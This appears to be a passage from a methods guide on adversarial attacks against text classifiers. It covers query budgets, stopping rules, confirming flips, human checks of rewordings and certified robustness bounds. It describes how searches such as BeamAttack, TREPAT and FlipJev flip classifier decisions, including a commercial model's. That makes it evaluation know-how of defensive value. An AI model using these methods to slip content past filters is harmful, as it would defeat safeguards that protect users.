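They used 0.9 for SST-2, Yelp and AG News, which guarantees a margin of 0.8, and 0.7 for SNLI, which guarantees 0.4. On SST-2, the simple detector now caught only 31% of TextFooler's flips. On AG News it still caught 82%, so a probability of 0.9 may be low for a classifier that is nearly certain about most ordinary texts. A tester can choose ε based on the classifier's usual confidence on unaltered texts.

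The longer searches reduced quality only slightly. Human raters' average score for how well the rewordings kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. Grammatical errors rose slightly. The raters saw 50 examples from each of three attacks. Every example had both a first flip and a more confident one, so the scores don't cover texts on which the search never reached the required probability.

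### How stable the flips are

A flip is unstable if another small edit restores the correct label. To test for this, Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, ran TextFooler on 1,000 AG News items that a small convolutional classifier had labelled correctly. Masking 40% of the words at random restored the correct label for about half of the flipped texts, while the classifier still labelled more than 90% of the originals correctly with the same masking. Replacing random words with synonyms also restored many correct labels.

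Many of the wrong labels evidently depended on a particular combination of replacements. But masking 40% of a text changes it drastically and removes some of the replacements, so the result doesn't measure how close each flip was to the decision boundary. The classifier is also much older than today's language models.

Wang and colleagues used the effect to build a detector. It makes 25 versions of a text with random synonyms, adds up the classifier's scores and flags the text if the winning label differs from the original prediction. A tester could similarly measure how stable a flip is by counting how many of the 25 versions keep the wrong label, which would take 25 extra queries per flip.

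However, a stable flip may be stable because the new label is right. Yin and colleagues built ADDMU, a detector that flags texts whose predictions vary when it masks words or switches off parts of the classifier at random. They asked workers to relabel BAE's rewordings of SST-2 sentences. The workers judged that the sentiment had changed in 60% of the flips that ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. A rule that requires a wide margin may favour such changes of meaning, which makes it more important to read the flips.

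A developer who only wants to find errors can stop the search at the first flip. A harmless rewording that gets the wrong label is an error even if the margin is 0.01. Requiring a larger margin is more useful for testing whether the error would survive a further rewording or a small update to the classifier.

### What a larger budget buys

Suppose a search submits random candidates for one text, and each has the same chance p of flipping the label, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and q tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^q. The chance of at least one flip is therefore

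1 − (1 − p)^q

Texts differ in difficulty, so the average success rate depends on the whole range of p. Suppose half the texts have p = 0.05 and the other half have p = 0.001:

| Tries | Success, easy texts | Success, hard texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 21% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% | 49% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 54% |
| 250 | 100% | 22% | 61% |
| 500 | 100% | 39% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

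The average rises quickly and then flattens because the easy texts flip first. After 50 tries, 93% of the texts that haven't flipped are hard ones, so raising the budget from 50 to 500 tries adds only 21 percentage points to the average.

Using the average p of 0.0255 for every text would hide this. The formula would then predict a success rate of 73% after 50 tries and almost 100% after 500.

The extra flips are also expensive. If the search stops at the first flip, the expected number of queries for one text is

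[1 − (1 − p)^q] / p

With a budget of 50 queries, the search uses about 18 on an easy text and 49 on a hard one, or 34 on average. With a budget of 500, it uses 20 and 394, or 207 on average. Raising the success rate from 49% to 70% therefore takes about six times as many queries.

The success rate at a small query budget poorly predicts the rate at a larger one. Suppose each try has an independent 5% chance of changing the classifier's decision on half the texts, and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The average success rate would be 49% after 50 tries per text and 70% after 500. If the chance on the harder half were zero instead, the averages would be 46% and 50%. The two cases would be hard to distinguish after 50 tries in a test of 100 texts, even though they differ by 20 percentage points after 500.

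### Why guided searches don't follow the formula

Greedy search, beam search and other guided methods violate the assumption that tries are independent. They use earlier scores to choose the next candidate, so the chance of a flip should rise as the text approaches the decision boundary. Queries that only rank words have almost no chance of producing a valid flip. Candidates in the same beam also share most of their edits, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

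Even a random search departs from the formula if it never submits the same candidate twice. Suppose a text has 60 possible candidates and three of them flip the label, so p is 0.05 at the start. After 20 different candidates, the chance of success is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 71%

The formula for independent tries gives 64%. The difference grows as the search approaches the end of the list.

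*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of a guided search that starts slowly. The search targets Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question about a text by returning a probability for each option. The attack appends a short string to the text instead of rewording it, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well rephrasing would work, but its stopping rules would work for either method.

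With up to 2,000 queries per text, the attack flipped 58 of 180 correct answers on nine datasets. The median successful search needed 1,380 queries, so a test that stopped at 500 would have missed most of these flips. If each text's chance of flipping stayed constant from query to query, flips would become rarer over time, and at least half would come in the first 1,000 queries. The later median suggests that the chance rose during the search. The attack was still finding new flips when the budget ran out.

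If each of q independent queries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^q. This formula helps explain why success rates flatten as the query budget grows, but testers shouldn't fit it to results from a guided search and extrapolate. It is safer to measure success at several budgets.

### TREPAT and its rivals with 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues designed TREPAT for small query budgets. They chose 50 queries for their main comparison because estimates of how many posts a social media site accepts from one user per day range from 10 to 100. Giving the search the classifier's scores was less realistic, because an ordinary user wouldn't see them.

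The experiments compared two versions of TREPAT with three other methods. The full version is the one described earlier, while the simple version submits the language model's rephrasings whole. The other methods were BERT-ATTACK, the greedy word-swapping search mentioned earlier; a modified BERT-ATTACK that takes the words in random order; and BeamAttack with small settings.

The table gives success rates against BERT, with the BODEGA score (success combined with similarity) in brackets.

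| Texts | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK, random order | BeamAttack | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 | 35% (0.23) | 35% (0.23) | 24% (0.17) | 56% (0.16) | 39% (0.23) |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 31% (0.23) | 17% (0.12) | 10% (0.09) | 64% (0.38) | 44% (0.33) |
| Twitter threads | 320 | 5% (0.03) | 6% (0.03) | 4% (0.03) | 17% (0.10) | 14% (0.12) |
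| News articles | 709 | 0% (0.00) | 11% (0.07) | 0% (0.00) | 30% (0.26) | 19% (0.17) |

Simple TREPAT had the highest success rate on all four kinds of text. A whole rephrasing makes many edits at once, so it can reach the decision boundary in fewer queries than a search that adds edits gradually. However, the result is less similar to the original, especially for short texts. On the propaganda sentences, simple TREPAT's successful rephrasings scored 0.54 for similarity in meaning and 0.46 for similarity in characters, compared with 0.71 and 0.82 for full TREPAT. The simple version is the best choice here by success rate alone, but full TREPAT or BERT-ATTACK does better on the combined score.

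Przybyła and colleagues repeated the comparison on an LSTM and two versions of Gemma, which makes 16 combinations of task and classifier. A version of TREPAT had the highest BODEGA score in 15 of them, including one tie with BERT-ATTACK. The exception was the larger Gemma model on propaganda, where BERT-ATTACK scored 0.25 and full TREPAT scored 0.24.

#### Why ranking every word fails on long texts

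Before BERT-ATTACK tries any replacement, it ranks the words in a text by removing each one and querying the classifier. With a limit of 50 queries, this leaves about 26 for replacements in an average propaganda sentence and about nine in a claim with evidence. An average news article would need 709 queries for the ranking alone, so the search reaches the limit before it tries any replacement. BERT-ATTACK changed none of the four classifiers' decisions on news articles.

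Taking the words in random order lets the search try replacements from the first query. On news articles, this raised the success rate from zero to 11% against BERT and to 28% against the smaller Gemma model. Simple TREPAT reached only 23% against Gemma, although its rewordings were closer in meaning to the original texts. On claims with evidence, however, random order lowered the success rate against BERT from 31% to 17%. Ranking the words first is useful if the budget can cover the ranking and still leave queries for the replacements.

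A partial ranking might be a good compromise. By the estimate given earlier, BinarySelect's halving method would need about 19 queries to find one influential word in a 709-word article, leaving 31 for replacements. The TREPAT comparison didn't include this method.

#### From 10 to 250 queries

Przybyła and colleagues also tested limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging the BODEGA score over all the tasks and classifiers. Both versions of TREPAT scored clearly higher than the other methods from 10 to 100 queries, and BeamAttack had an advantage only at 250.

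The small budgets disadvantaged BeamAttack in particular. It used a beam width of 10, a branching factor of 10 and a target of five flips, so expanding a full beam by one word could take about 100 queries. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that they adapted BERT-ATTACK to the query limit but found no equally obvious way to adapt BeamAttack. The comparison therefore shows how these versions perform with few queries, and a better-tuned beam search might do better.

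Fazla and colleagues ran BeamAttack without the 50-query limit and with a wider beam against a BERT classifier for the same news task. It changed the classifier's decision on every article, using an average of 4,328 queries. In the 50-query test, its success rate was zero. Readers can learn very little about the classifier from either success rate without knowing the query budget.

### Collecting several flips

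BeamAttack collects a set number of rephrasings that change the classifier's decision, then chooses the one closest in meaning to the original. Fazla and colleagues tested whether collecting 20 instead of 10 would help against their adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier.

| Texts | Number of texts | Queries, 10 flips | Queries, 20 flips | Combined score, 10 flips | Combined score, 20 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
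| Twitter threads | 20 | 37,765 | 37,576 | 0.551 | 0.550 |
| Propaganda passages | 30 | 3,657 | 3,745 | 0.513 | 0.510 |
| COVID-19 posts | 10 | 5,505 | 5,505 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

Doubling the number of flips collected before stopping, from 10 to 20, made almost no difference to quality or the number of queries. This is probably because the beam kept 20 or 40 texts at a time, and many of them could flip in the same step once the search reached the decision boundary. The search would then end at the same point with either target, which fits the identical query counts for the COVID-19 posts. Texts in one beam also tend to share most of their edits, so the extra flips add little to choose from.

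The test used small samples and didn't include a search that stops at the first flip. Its results suggest that 20 flips are no better than 10, but they don't show how much is gained by going from one to 10. A tester can find out by saving the first flip from each run and comparing it with the one the search finally chooses. If the two are usually alike, stopping at the first flip is enough.

Requiring the collected flips to differ from one another by at least two or three edits might give a better set to choose from than collecting more flips. If the budget runs out early, the search should return the best flip it has found. Otherwise, a text with nine flips would count as a failure under a rule that requires ten.

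### Stalled searches and restarts

Some searches stop when the score no longer improves. TextAttack has an option, off by default, that ends a genetic search if the search finds no candidate with a better score. This saves queries on texts that are far from changing the classifier's decision, but it can end a search too early if the change requires two edits that don't improve the score individually.

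Allowing a longer period without improvement reduces the risk of stopping too early. The search can also make larger changes when it stalls. FlipJev makes one extra edit to each new candidate after every ten generations without improvement, and it continues until it finds a flip or uses up its budget. If the classifier's scores vary at random, a small apparent improvement may be noise, so the stopping rule should also set a minimum size for an improvement. With label-only access, the search has no score to measure progress towards the first flip.

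A restart abandons the current search path and begins again, which helps only if the runs differ in some way. If the runs of a randomised search are independent and each succeeds with probability r, then at least one of R runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)^R.

Whether several short runs are better than one long run depends on when flips usually appear. Suppose one run of 2,000 queries has a 40% chance of flipping a text. If a run of 500 queries has a 30% chance, four of them have a 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, chance. But if a run of 500 has only a 5% chance, four have about a 19% chance, so the long run is better. FlipJev's late successes suggest that splitting its 2,000 queries into short runs would have lowered its success rate.

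TREPAT partially restarts its search when it rephrases the best candidate so far. This keeps the progress towards the decision boundary, but it also keeps any damage to the meaning and can't escape a bad early edit. Restarting from the original text loses that progress but discards the damage and any bad early edits.

All runs on the same text should share one query budget. In FlipJev's email test, 11 of 28 searches (39%) succeeded. Those searches covered only nine emails, with two to six searches each, and seven of the nine emails had at least one success. The 39% is the success rate for a single search of up to 2,000 queries. It isn't directly comparable to the seven out of nine, which is the success rate for repeated searches that could use up to 12,000 queries on one email.

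### False flips from random outputs

Some classifiers, such as a language model that samples its answer at random, can return different answers to the same text. A search can then record a changed decision that the rephrasing did not cause.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label 99% of the time for every candidate, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 200 queries is

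1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If each query has an independent 1% chance of returning a wrong label, whatever the wording, a search that stops at the first wrong label will report success on about 87% of texts within 200 queries, even though no rewording had any effect. This rate rises with the query budget, from 39% at 50 queries to over 99.9% at 1,000.

Guided searches are especially vulnerable to random variation in the score because they move towards the decision boundary, where a small variation can change the label. When Liu and colleagues sent Jev identical requests for attacked emails, the probabilities it returned had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. If a wrong answer's probability averages 0.45 and varies normally with a standard deviation of 0.035, a single query will exceed 0.50 about 8% of the time. At an average of 0.30, this would almost never happen.

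#### Confirming a flip

FlipJev deals with this by repeating the query. When its best candidate flips the answer, the search submits the same text three more times and accepts the flip only if at least two of the three repeats agree. If each query has an independent error rate e, a false flip passes the repeats with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

For an error rate of 1%, the chance that at least two of three repeat queries are wrong is about 0.0003. A candidate must first produce an error and then pass this check, so its chance of being a confirmed false flip is about 0.000003. Over 200 candidates, the check lowers the chance of accepting at least one false flip from 87% to about 0.06%. It adds few queries, since 200 candidates produce two false alarms on average, which need six repeat queries.

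The rule is less reliable near the decision boundary. With an error rate of 8%, a false flip passes the repeats 1.8% of the time. A search that submits 200 candidates with this error rate has about a 25% chance of confirming at least one false flip. More repeats or a required margin would reduce the risk.

FlipJev stops searching at the first confirmed flip or after 2,000 queries. If it confirms a flip, it tries to shorten the added text by deleting words from right to left, keeping each deletion if the answer still flips on a single query. Because a single query can be wrong, it then confirms the shortened version the same way it confirmed the original flip, and goes back to the longer version if this fails.

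Liu and colleagues then retested each confirmed flip on the nine datasets with ten fresh queries. Of the 58 flips, 50 held on at least six of the ten. Counting only these would lower the success rate from 32% to 28%. The retest is the better measure because its queries were not used to choose the flips. The eight that failed may lie close to the decision boundary, and shortening the added text could have moved some of them closer.

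Repeating a query helps only if the classifier runs again each time. A service that stores its answers may return the first one every time, which would make a false flip look stable. The original text needs repeated queries too, because if its label is unreliable, an ordinary error can look like the effect of rewording. On the nine datasets, Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by attacking only correct answers with a probability of at least 0.8, so their success rate applies to confident answers.

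### Fixing the rule before the test

A tester who looks at the results before choosing a stopping rule can make a classifier look stronger or weaker than it is. Ending the test just after a lucky run of flips raises the success rate, and so does giving extra restarts only to the texts that failed. The written rule should cover:

- the goal, including any required margin and the number of flips to collect
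- the query budget per text, and whether it includes ranking, confirmation, restarts and repeated candidates whose answers the program has stored
- how long the search may continue without improvement, and what counts as an improvement
- the number of restarts, their random seeds and how they share the budget
- the number of repeat queries for each apparent flip, and how many must agree.

Trying several rules is reasonable if the tester does so on separate texts. In FlipJev's experiments, 5 of the first 16 email searches succeeded. Liu and colleagues then wrote four new starting strings based on what had worked, and 6 of the next 12 searches, which used these strings, succeeded. That higher rate is hard to interpret because the later searches included emails from the earlier rounds. For the nine other datasets, they used the most successful string from the email tests on new texts, so the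 58 successes out of 180 are a fairer measure of how well it works.

A study can fix its stopping rule and still report results for several budgets. If the search records how many queries it has used when it confirms each flip, one run with a limit of 500 also gives the success rates at 50, 100 and 250. This works only if the search would make the same choices under every limit. PivotAttack needs a separate run for each budget because its edit limit depends on how many queries are left.

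## Checking the flips and interpreting failed searches

An attack success rate can be a misleading measure of a classifier because it counts every flip as an error and every failed search as a sign of robustness. A rewording may have changed the text's meaning, in which case the new label may be right, and another search may find a flip where the first one failed.

### How many flips survive a reading

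A search can flip a classifier's decision without preserving the text's meaning, as happened in InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition in which six teams attacked classifiers that judge the credibility of texts. BeamAttack, entered by Fazla and colleagues under the team name TextTrojaners, flipped every text in the fact-checking task against an adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* that people read 100 randomly chosen flips from each team. They judged that only 7% of BeamAttack's flips kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

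The table compares the six entries on that task and classifier. The automatic similarity score comes from BLEURT, a program that estimates how close two texts are in meaning.

| Entry | What it changes | Success rate | Automatic similarity | Meaning kept, according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | Characters or words | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | Characters and spaces | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
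| Palöri | Words | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | Words | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (BeamAttack) | Words | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |

BeamAttack had the second-highest automatic similarity score but the lowest score from readers. SINAI's attack replaces letters with lookalikes, such as "l" with "1", so it isn't a rewording. The three entries that only replaced or deleted whole words kept the meaning in at most 14% of their flips.

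Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked language model caused many of the changed meanings and that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. The organisers noticed changed times and places in OpenFact's flips, which matter a great deal in fact-checking. The TREPAT paper gives an example in which BERT-ATTACK changed a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to say 1987. The new claim is false, so a classifier that changes its label from "true" to "false" is correct.

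#### The limits of the sample

With 100 flips, a result of 7% is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 14%, so the order of the bottom three entries could be chance. The organisers chose fact-checking because small edits are especially likely to change the meaning there, so the 7% is weak evidence of how BeamAttack would perform on film reviews. Nearly all the flips came from one classifier (96% of BeamAttack's, by Fazla and colleagues' count).

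One participant and one organiser judged each pair of texts, and another organiser settled disagreements. Participants had an interest in the ranking, which is a good reason to use outsiders. The first two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. This statistic corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If chance alone would make two people agree on half the pairs, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed on 76%. This is moderate agreement, which leaves many doubtful cases, but not enough to turn a result of 7% into a good one.

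#### Same meaning or same label?

Other human checks gave much higher figures, partly because they asked a different question. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) describes an attack that inserts grammatical mistakes. Two of its authors labelled 100 attacked sentence pairs from MNLI, an entailment dataset, and 100 attacked film-review sentences. They gave the attacked version the same label as the original in about 88% of cases on both datasets. Agreement among the original MNLI annotators was around 92%, so some of the mismatches were probably unrelated to the attack.

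Keeping the correct label is easier than keeping the meaning. If a search changes "I saw it on Monday" to "I saw it on Tuesday" in a film review, the meaning changes but the correct sentiment label doesn't. A classifier that changes its decision has therefore made an error. Someone looking for errors mainly needs to know whether the correct label is still the same. Someone studying how a spammer or propagandist would get a particular message past a filter also needs to know whether the message survived. An annotator can answer both questions about the same text.

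### Why stricter constraints can't replace readers

A tester who raises the similarity thresholds to avoid this work may find far fewer flips. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues found that rewordings from existing attacks often changed the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. To preserve meaning as judged by human readers, they had to raise the minimum similarity considerably, both between the swapped words and between the whole sentences. When they adjusted the constraints for both meaning and grammar, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

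Stricter thresholds also remove valid rewordings and still let some invalid ones through, so that fall doesn't equal the number of invalid flips. Tuning the thresholds is worthwhile because it leaves people fewer invalid flips to read, but they still need to read the flips that pass.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) summarises Morris and colleagues' four-part standard. The edit must keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, change few characters and avoid looking suspicious in context. An academic paper with one word of Shakespearean English might pass on meaning and grammar but would still look odd. How much the last three criteria matter depends on the purpose of the test. For example, a developer whose users make typing mistakes has no reason to reject a flip because of a wrong verb ending.

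### TREPAT's blind comparison

Przybyła and colleagues had two linguists compare TREPAT, the language-model attack described earlier, with its strongest rival for each combination of task and classifier. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the rival was a version of BERT-ATTACK. The linguists saw the original text and two modified versions, labelled A and B in random order, with the changes highlighted. They chose which version better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. They could also answer "both" or "neither", but the instructions encouraged them to pick one.

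The table gives the share of stated preferences that went to TREPAT.

| Texts | Cases | Better at keeping the meaning | More natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Claims with evidence | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Twitter threads | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| News articles | 44 | 75% | 59% |

TREPAT was clearly better at keeping the meaning. Its rephrasings were less natural on claims with evidence, where they sometimes repeated information, as in "1986 american movie" in a sentence that already called the film American.

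These judgements are relative, so a tester can't use them to work out how many of TREPAT's flips are valid. A method can win 75% of comparisons and still change the meaning every time, if the other method usually changes it more. The sample also includes only texts that both methods flipped, so it leaves out those that only TREPAT flipped. Where both linguists judged the same case and each made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Guessing between two options would produce about 50% agreement, so the naturalness results deserve little weight.

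### A checking procedure

The blind order of A and B is worth copying, but a tester who wants a corrected success rate needs absolute judgements. This procedure combines the useful parts of the studies above:

1. Read every flip if possible. Otherwise, draw a random sample and fix its size in advance. Picking the most convincing flips makes the sample useless for calculating a rate.
2. Mix in some unedited texts and some edits that obviously change the correct label. Disagreement on the unedited texts shows how much the annotators differ without any attack, and missed changes show whether they are paying attention.
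3. Recruit at least two annotators with no stake in the result. Don't tell them which search produced a text or what the classifier's labels were.
4. Show the edited text alone and ask for its correct label. Knowing the original label would make it tempting to repeat it.
5. Then show the original and edited texts together and ask whether the meaning is the same and whether the edited text makes sense. Highlight the differences, because it is easy to miss a changed digit in a long article.
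6. Have the annotators work separately. Report their raw agreement and kappa before a further person settles the disagreements.
7. Count a flip as valid only if the correct label is unchanged and the text makes sense. If the test concerns a message that has to survive, also require the same meaning.

This isn't a large job. The InCrediblAE organisers asked participants to set aside about an hour for 100 pairs.

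### The corrected success rate

The corrected rate is the original success rate multiplied by the share of flips that are valid:

valid success rate = (flips / attacked texts) × (valid flips / flips checked)

If a search flips 80 of 100 texts and the annotators accept 25% of the flips, 20 flips are valid, and the success rate drops from 80% to 20%.

Checking only a sample of the flips adds uncertainty. If a larger test flips 800 of 1,000 texts and annotators accept 10 of the 40 flips they read, the estimated valid success rate is still 20%. But 10 out of 40 is compatible with a true share of valid flips of roughly 13% to 41%, which puts the valid success rate between 10% and 33%. Reading a few hundred flips would narrow this range a good deal.

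The correction can reverse a ranking. In InCrediblAE's automatic ranking, averaged over all tasks and classifiers, BeamAttack came second and SINAI last. On the fact-checking task, which people evaluated manually, multiplying the table's columns gives about 65% for MMU_NLP, 50% for SINAI and 7% for BeamAttack.

However, the share of texts that have a valid flip may be higher than 20%. On the other 60 texts that the search flipped, it stopped at an invalid flip, and a few more queries might have produced a valid one. The search should reject invalid flips and continue within the same query budget. Until it does, those 60 texts count as failed searches.

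### What a failed search covers

One valid flip proves that the classifier has a weakness, no matter how simple the search was or how many queries it took, because anyone can submit the same text and see the wrong label. A failed search proves only that none of the candidates it tried caused a flip. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call this an asymmetry between success and failure, and recommend reporting failed attacks together with the search used.

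In the FinBERT experiment described earlier, the share of sentences with a flip rose from about 11% when four paraphrases of each sentence were tested to 31% with 25 and 39% with all of them. A tester who stopped at four would have recorded a failed search for many sentences even though the full list contained a flip.

That experiment used embedding similarity to judge validity. InCrediblAE makes it hard to accept a similarity score as proof of validity, so the 39% success rate needs the same human check as any other.

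#### When failure would be informative

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out when a failed search would be good evidence. They treat the permitted rephrasings of a text as points in a region around it, whose radius is the largest embedding distance allowed. If the candidates fill this region densely, a failed search leaves little room for an undetected flip. Specifically, if every point in a slightly smaller region is at most ε times the radius away from some candidate, a failed search rules out flips up to a distance of (1 − 2ε) times the radius. If ε is 0.1, that is 80% of the permitted distance.

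This result holds in a linear approximation, and a search can rarely generate candidates as densely as it requires. The number of random candidates needed grows at least as fast as (1/δ)^q, where δ is the spacing and q is the number of independent directions in which a rephrasing can move the text. With ten directions, halving the spacing takes about a thousand times as many candidates. The paper's guarantee for random sampling also doesn't cover generators that choose from a discrete set of paraphrases, as most searches of this kind do.

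For a particular classifier, it would be enough for the candidates to cover the one direction that leads most directly to the decision boundary, but the FinBERT paraphrases didn't cover even that. The largest stretch without a candidate along that direction was typically about 83% of the permitted distance, and at smaller distances there were no candidates at all.

### A margin adjusted for movement

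Some failures deserve more suspicion than others. An ordinary score margin is a poor guide to which, because it ignores how easily rephrasing can move the text. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore propose an adjusted margin, which can be written as

Z(x) = m(x) / s(x)

Here m(x) is the margin in the classifier's raw scores, and s(x) is the most that a rephrasing can reduce this margin per unit of embedding distance. Z(x) then estimates how far from the original a rephrasing must be to flip the decision.

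Suppose one sentence has a margin of 4, which rephrasing can reduce by at most 8 per unit of distance, and another has a margin of 2, which rephrasing can reduce by at most 2 per unit. Their adjusted margins are 0.5 and 1, so the first sentence is easier to flip even though its ordinary margin is wider.

The adjusted margin ranked FinBERT's sentences well. Given one sentence that had a flip within the median distance and one that didn't, it ranked the vulnerable one first about 91% of the time. Its rank correlation with the distance to the nearest flip was 0.58, but this is the doubtful figure mentioned earlier, based on 184 sentences.

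The adjusted margin was much worse at predicting the distance itself, underestimating it for every sentence. Under the linear approximation, about 97% of sentences could be flipped within the largest distance considered, but the search found flips for 39%. Both the sparse candidates and the approximation contribute to this gap, so it does not show that the search missed flips for 58% of sentences.

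Calculating s(x) requires the target classifier's internal representation of the text, so an outsider who sees only the classifier's scores can't use the method. A developer could use it to decide which failed searches should get more queries.

### When the search finds no flips at all

Suppose a search attacks n texts and flips none. The success rate is 0%, but a different sample might have contained a vulnerable text. If the search would flip a share a of all such texts, the chance of no flips in n independent trials is (1 − a)^n. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for a gives an upper bound:

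a ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

The bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Texts attacked, with no flips | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a search flips none of 100 texts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is no higher than about 3%. A single flip would raise that bound to about 4.7%.

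Each text counts as one trial, even if the search sends the classifier 1,000 rephrasings of it. The texts must be independent of each other, and 100 sentences from five articles are unlikely to be. The texts must also be a random sample of those the tester wants to draw conclusions about.

The bound applies only to this search procedure, with its candidates, constraints and query budget. BeamAttack failed on all 400 news articles with 50 queries each, which gives a bound of about 0.7%, yet the larger search described earlier flipped every article. The bound was correct for the small search but greatly understated how vulnerable the classifier was. Testing more articles would have tightened the bound, but it still would not have applied to the larger search.

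### Scores that hide weaknesses

A search can also fail because the classifier's scores don't show which rephrasings are closer to changing its decision. Raina and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. A classifier is miscalibrated if its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. When its confidence is extreme, a search can miss rephrasings that would change the decision, making the classifier look more robust than it is.

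If a two-label classifier's raw score for "positive" is 60 higher than its raw score for "negative", the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^(−60)), which a computer normally rounds to exactly 1. Replacing "perfect" with "flawless" might cut the gap to 44, which is progress toward a flip, but the probability still rounds to 1, the same as for an edit that does nothing. A greedy or beam search therefore chooses between the two edits more or less at random.

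Dividing the raw scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities brings the difference back. At a temperature of 20, the gap of 60 becomes 3 and the gap of 44 becomes 2.2:

| Text | Gap in raw scores | Probability of "positive", temperature 1 | Probability of "positive", temperature 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| With "flawless" | 44 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| With the useless edit | 60 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

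The temperature changes the scores the search receives but not which label scores highest, so the classifier makes the same decisions and the same errors. Extremely low confidence can cause the same problem if a service rounds its output, since 0.503 and 0.501 both become 0.50.

Some training methods make a classifier's scores more extreme, whether or not anyone intends it. A fall in the success rate after retraining may therefore mean that the classifier has fewer errors or that the search can't find them any more. A tester can check in several ways:

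- Make 100 single-word edits and count how many change the score visibly. If hardly any do, a guided search has little to work with.
- Repeat the search on raw scores, or on probabilities recalculated at several temperatures. Choose the temperature on separate texts. If the success rate rises, the original scores were hiding flips.
- If only rounded probabilities are available, run a label-only search on the same texts. It doesn't use the scores, so extreme confidence can't mislead it.
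- Submit the flips found before retraining, and flips found on other models, to the new classifier. This needs no guidance from its scores either.

If a label-only search finds more flips than a score-based search with the same edits, constraints and budget, that is a strong warning sign that the scores are misleading, because they should help the search. If none of these checks raises the success rate, misleading scores are less likely, but this doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

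### Exhaustive checking and certified bounds

The simplest way to prove that no flip exists is to try every candidate. The 12-word sentence used earlier has 60 candidates if one word may change and 1,710 if up to two may change, few enough for many in-house tests to try them all. If none of the 1,710 flips the label, and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, then no rewording in that search space can flip it. With no limit on the number of changes, there are over two billion candidates, which is too many to try in practice.

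A certified bound covers all the candidates without trying them one by one. Logistic regression makes this easy because each word adds a fixed amount to the total. Suppose a review has a total of 2.2, and three of its words have replacements. The worst replacement for each word lowers the total by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Together they lower it to 0.3, so the label stays "positive" for every combination. For the 12-word sentence with five replacements per word, looking up 60 weights would show whether any of the two billion candidates changes the label.

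#### Bounds for neural networks

For neural networks, which don't simply add up words, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) uses interval bound propagation. This method starts with the lowest and highest values that each number in the input can take under the permitted replacements, then calculates lower and upper bounds on the results of each layer. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound for every other label, no combination of permitted replacements can change the decision.

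The intervals are often wider than the true ranges because they don't account for how the numbers in the network depend on one another. Suppose two numbers always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up over the layers. If the bounds don't prove that the classifier is robust on a text, it may still be robust there, and developers usually have to train a network specially to get useful bounds. The method also requires access to the model's parameters.

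Randomised smoothing, a later approach, needs only the classifier's outputs. It replaces words at random many times, classifies each version and takes a majority vote. Two texts that differ by permitted replacements produce overlapping sets of random versions. If at most 10% of the versions differ, a label's share of the vote can change by at most 10 percentage points, so a label with 65% of the vote keeps at least 55% and remains the majority. The guarantee covers the voting system, not the original classifier. It also takes many queries, and because the votes come from a sample, it holds only with a stated confidence.

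Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a certificate that compares a text's margin with the largest movement a rephrasing could cause in any direction. It was close to useless for FinBERT because little of that movement leads towards the boundary. Even at small distances, its upper bound on the share of vulnerable sentences was near 100%. The certificate also relies on the linear approximation, so it doesn't guarantee anything about actual paraphrases.

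#### Using both kinds of evidence

Searches give an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy against the worst possible candidates, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly, a search flips 45 of them, and a certificate covers 30 of the remaining 45. If both used the same search space, the worst-case accuracy is between 30% and 45%. The 15 texts with neither a flip nor a certificate are undecided, so additional queries are best used on them.

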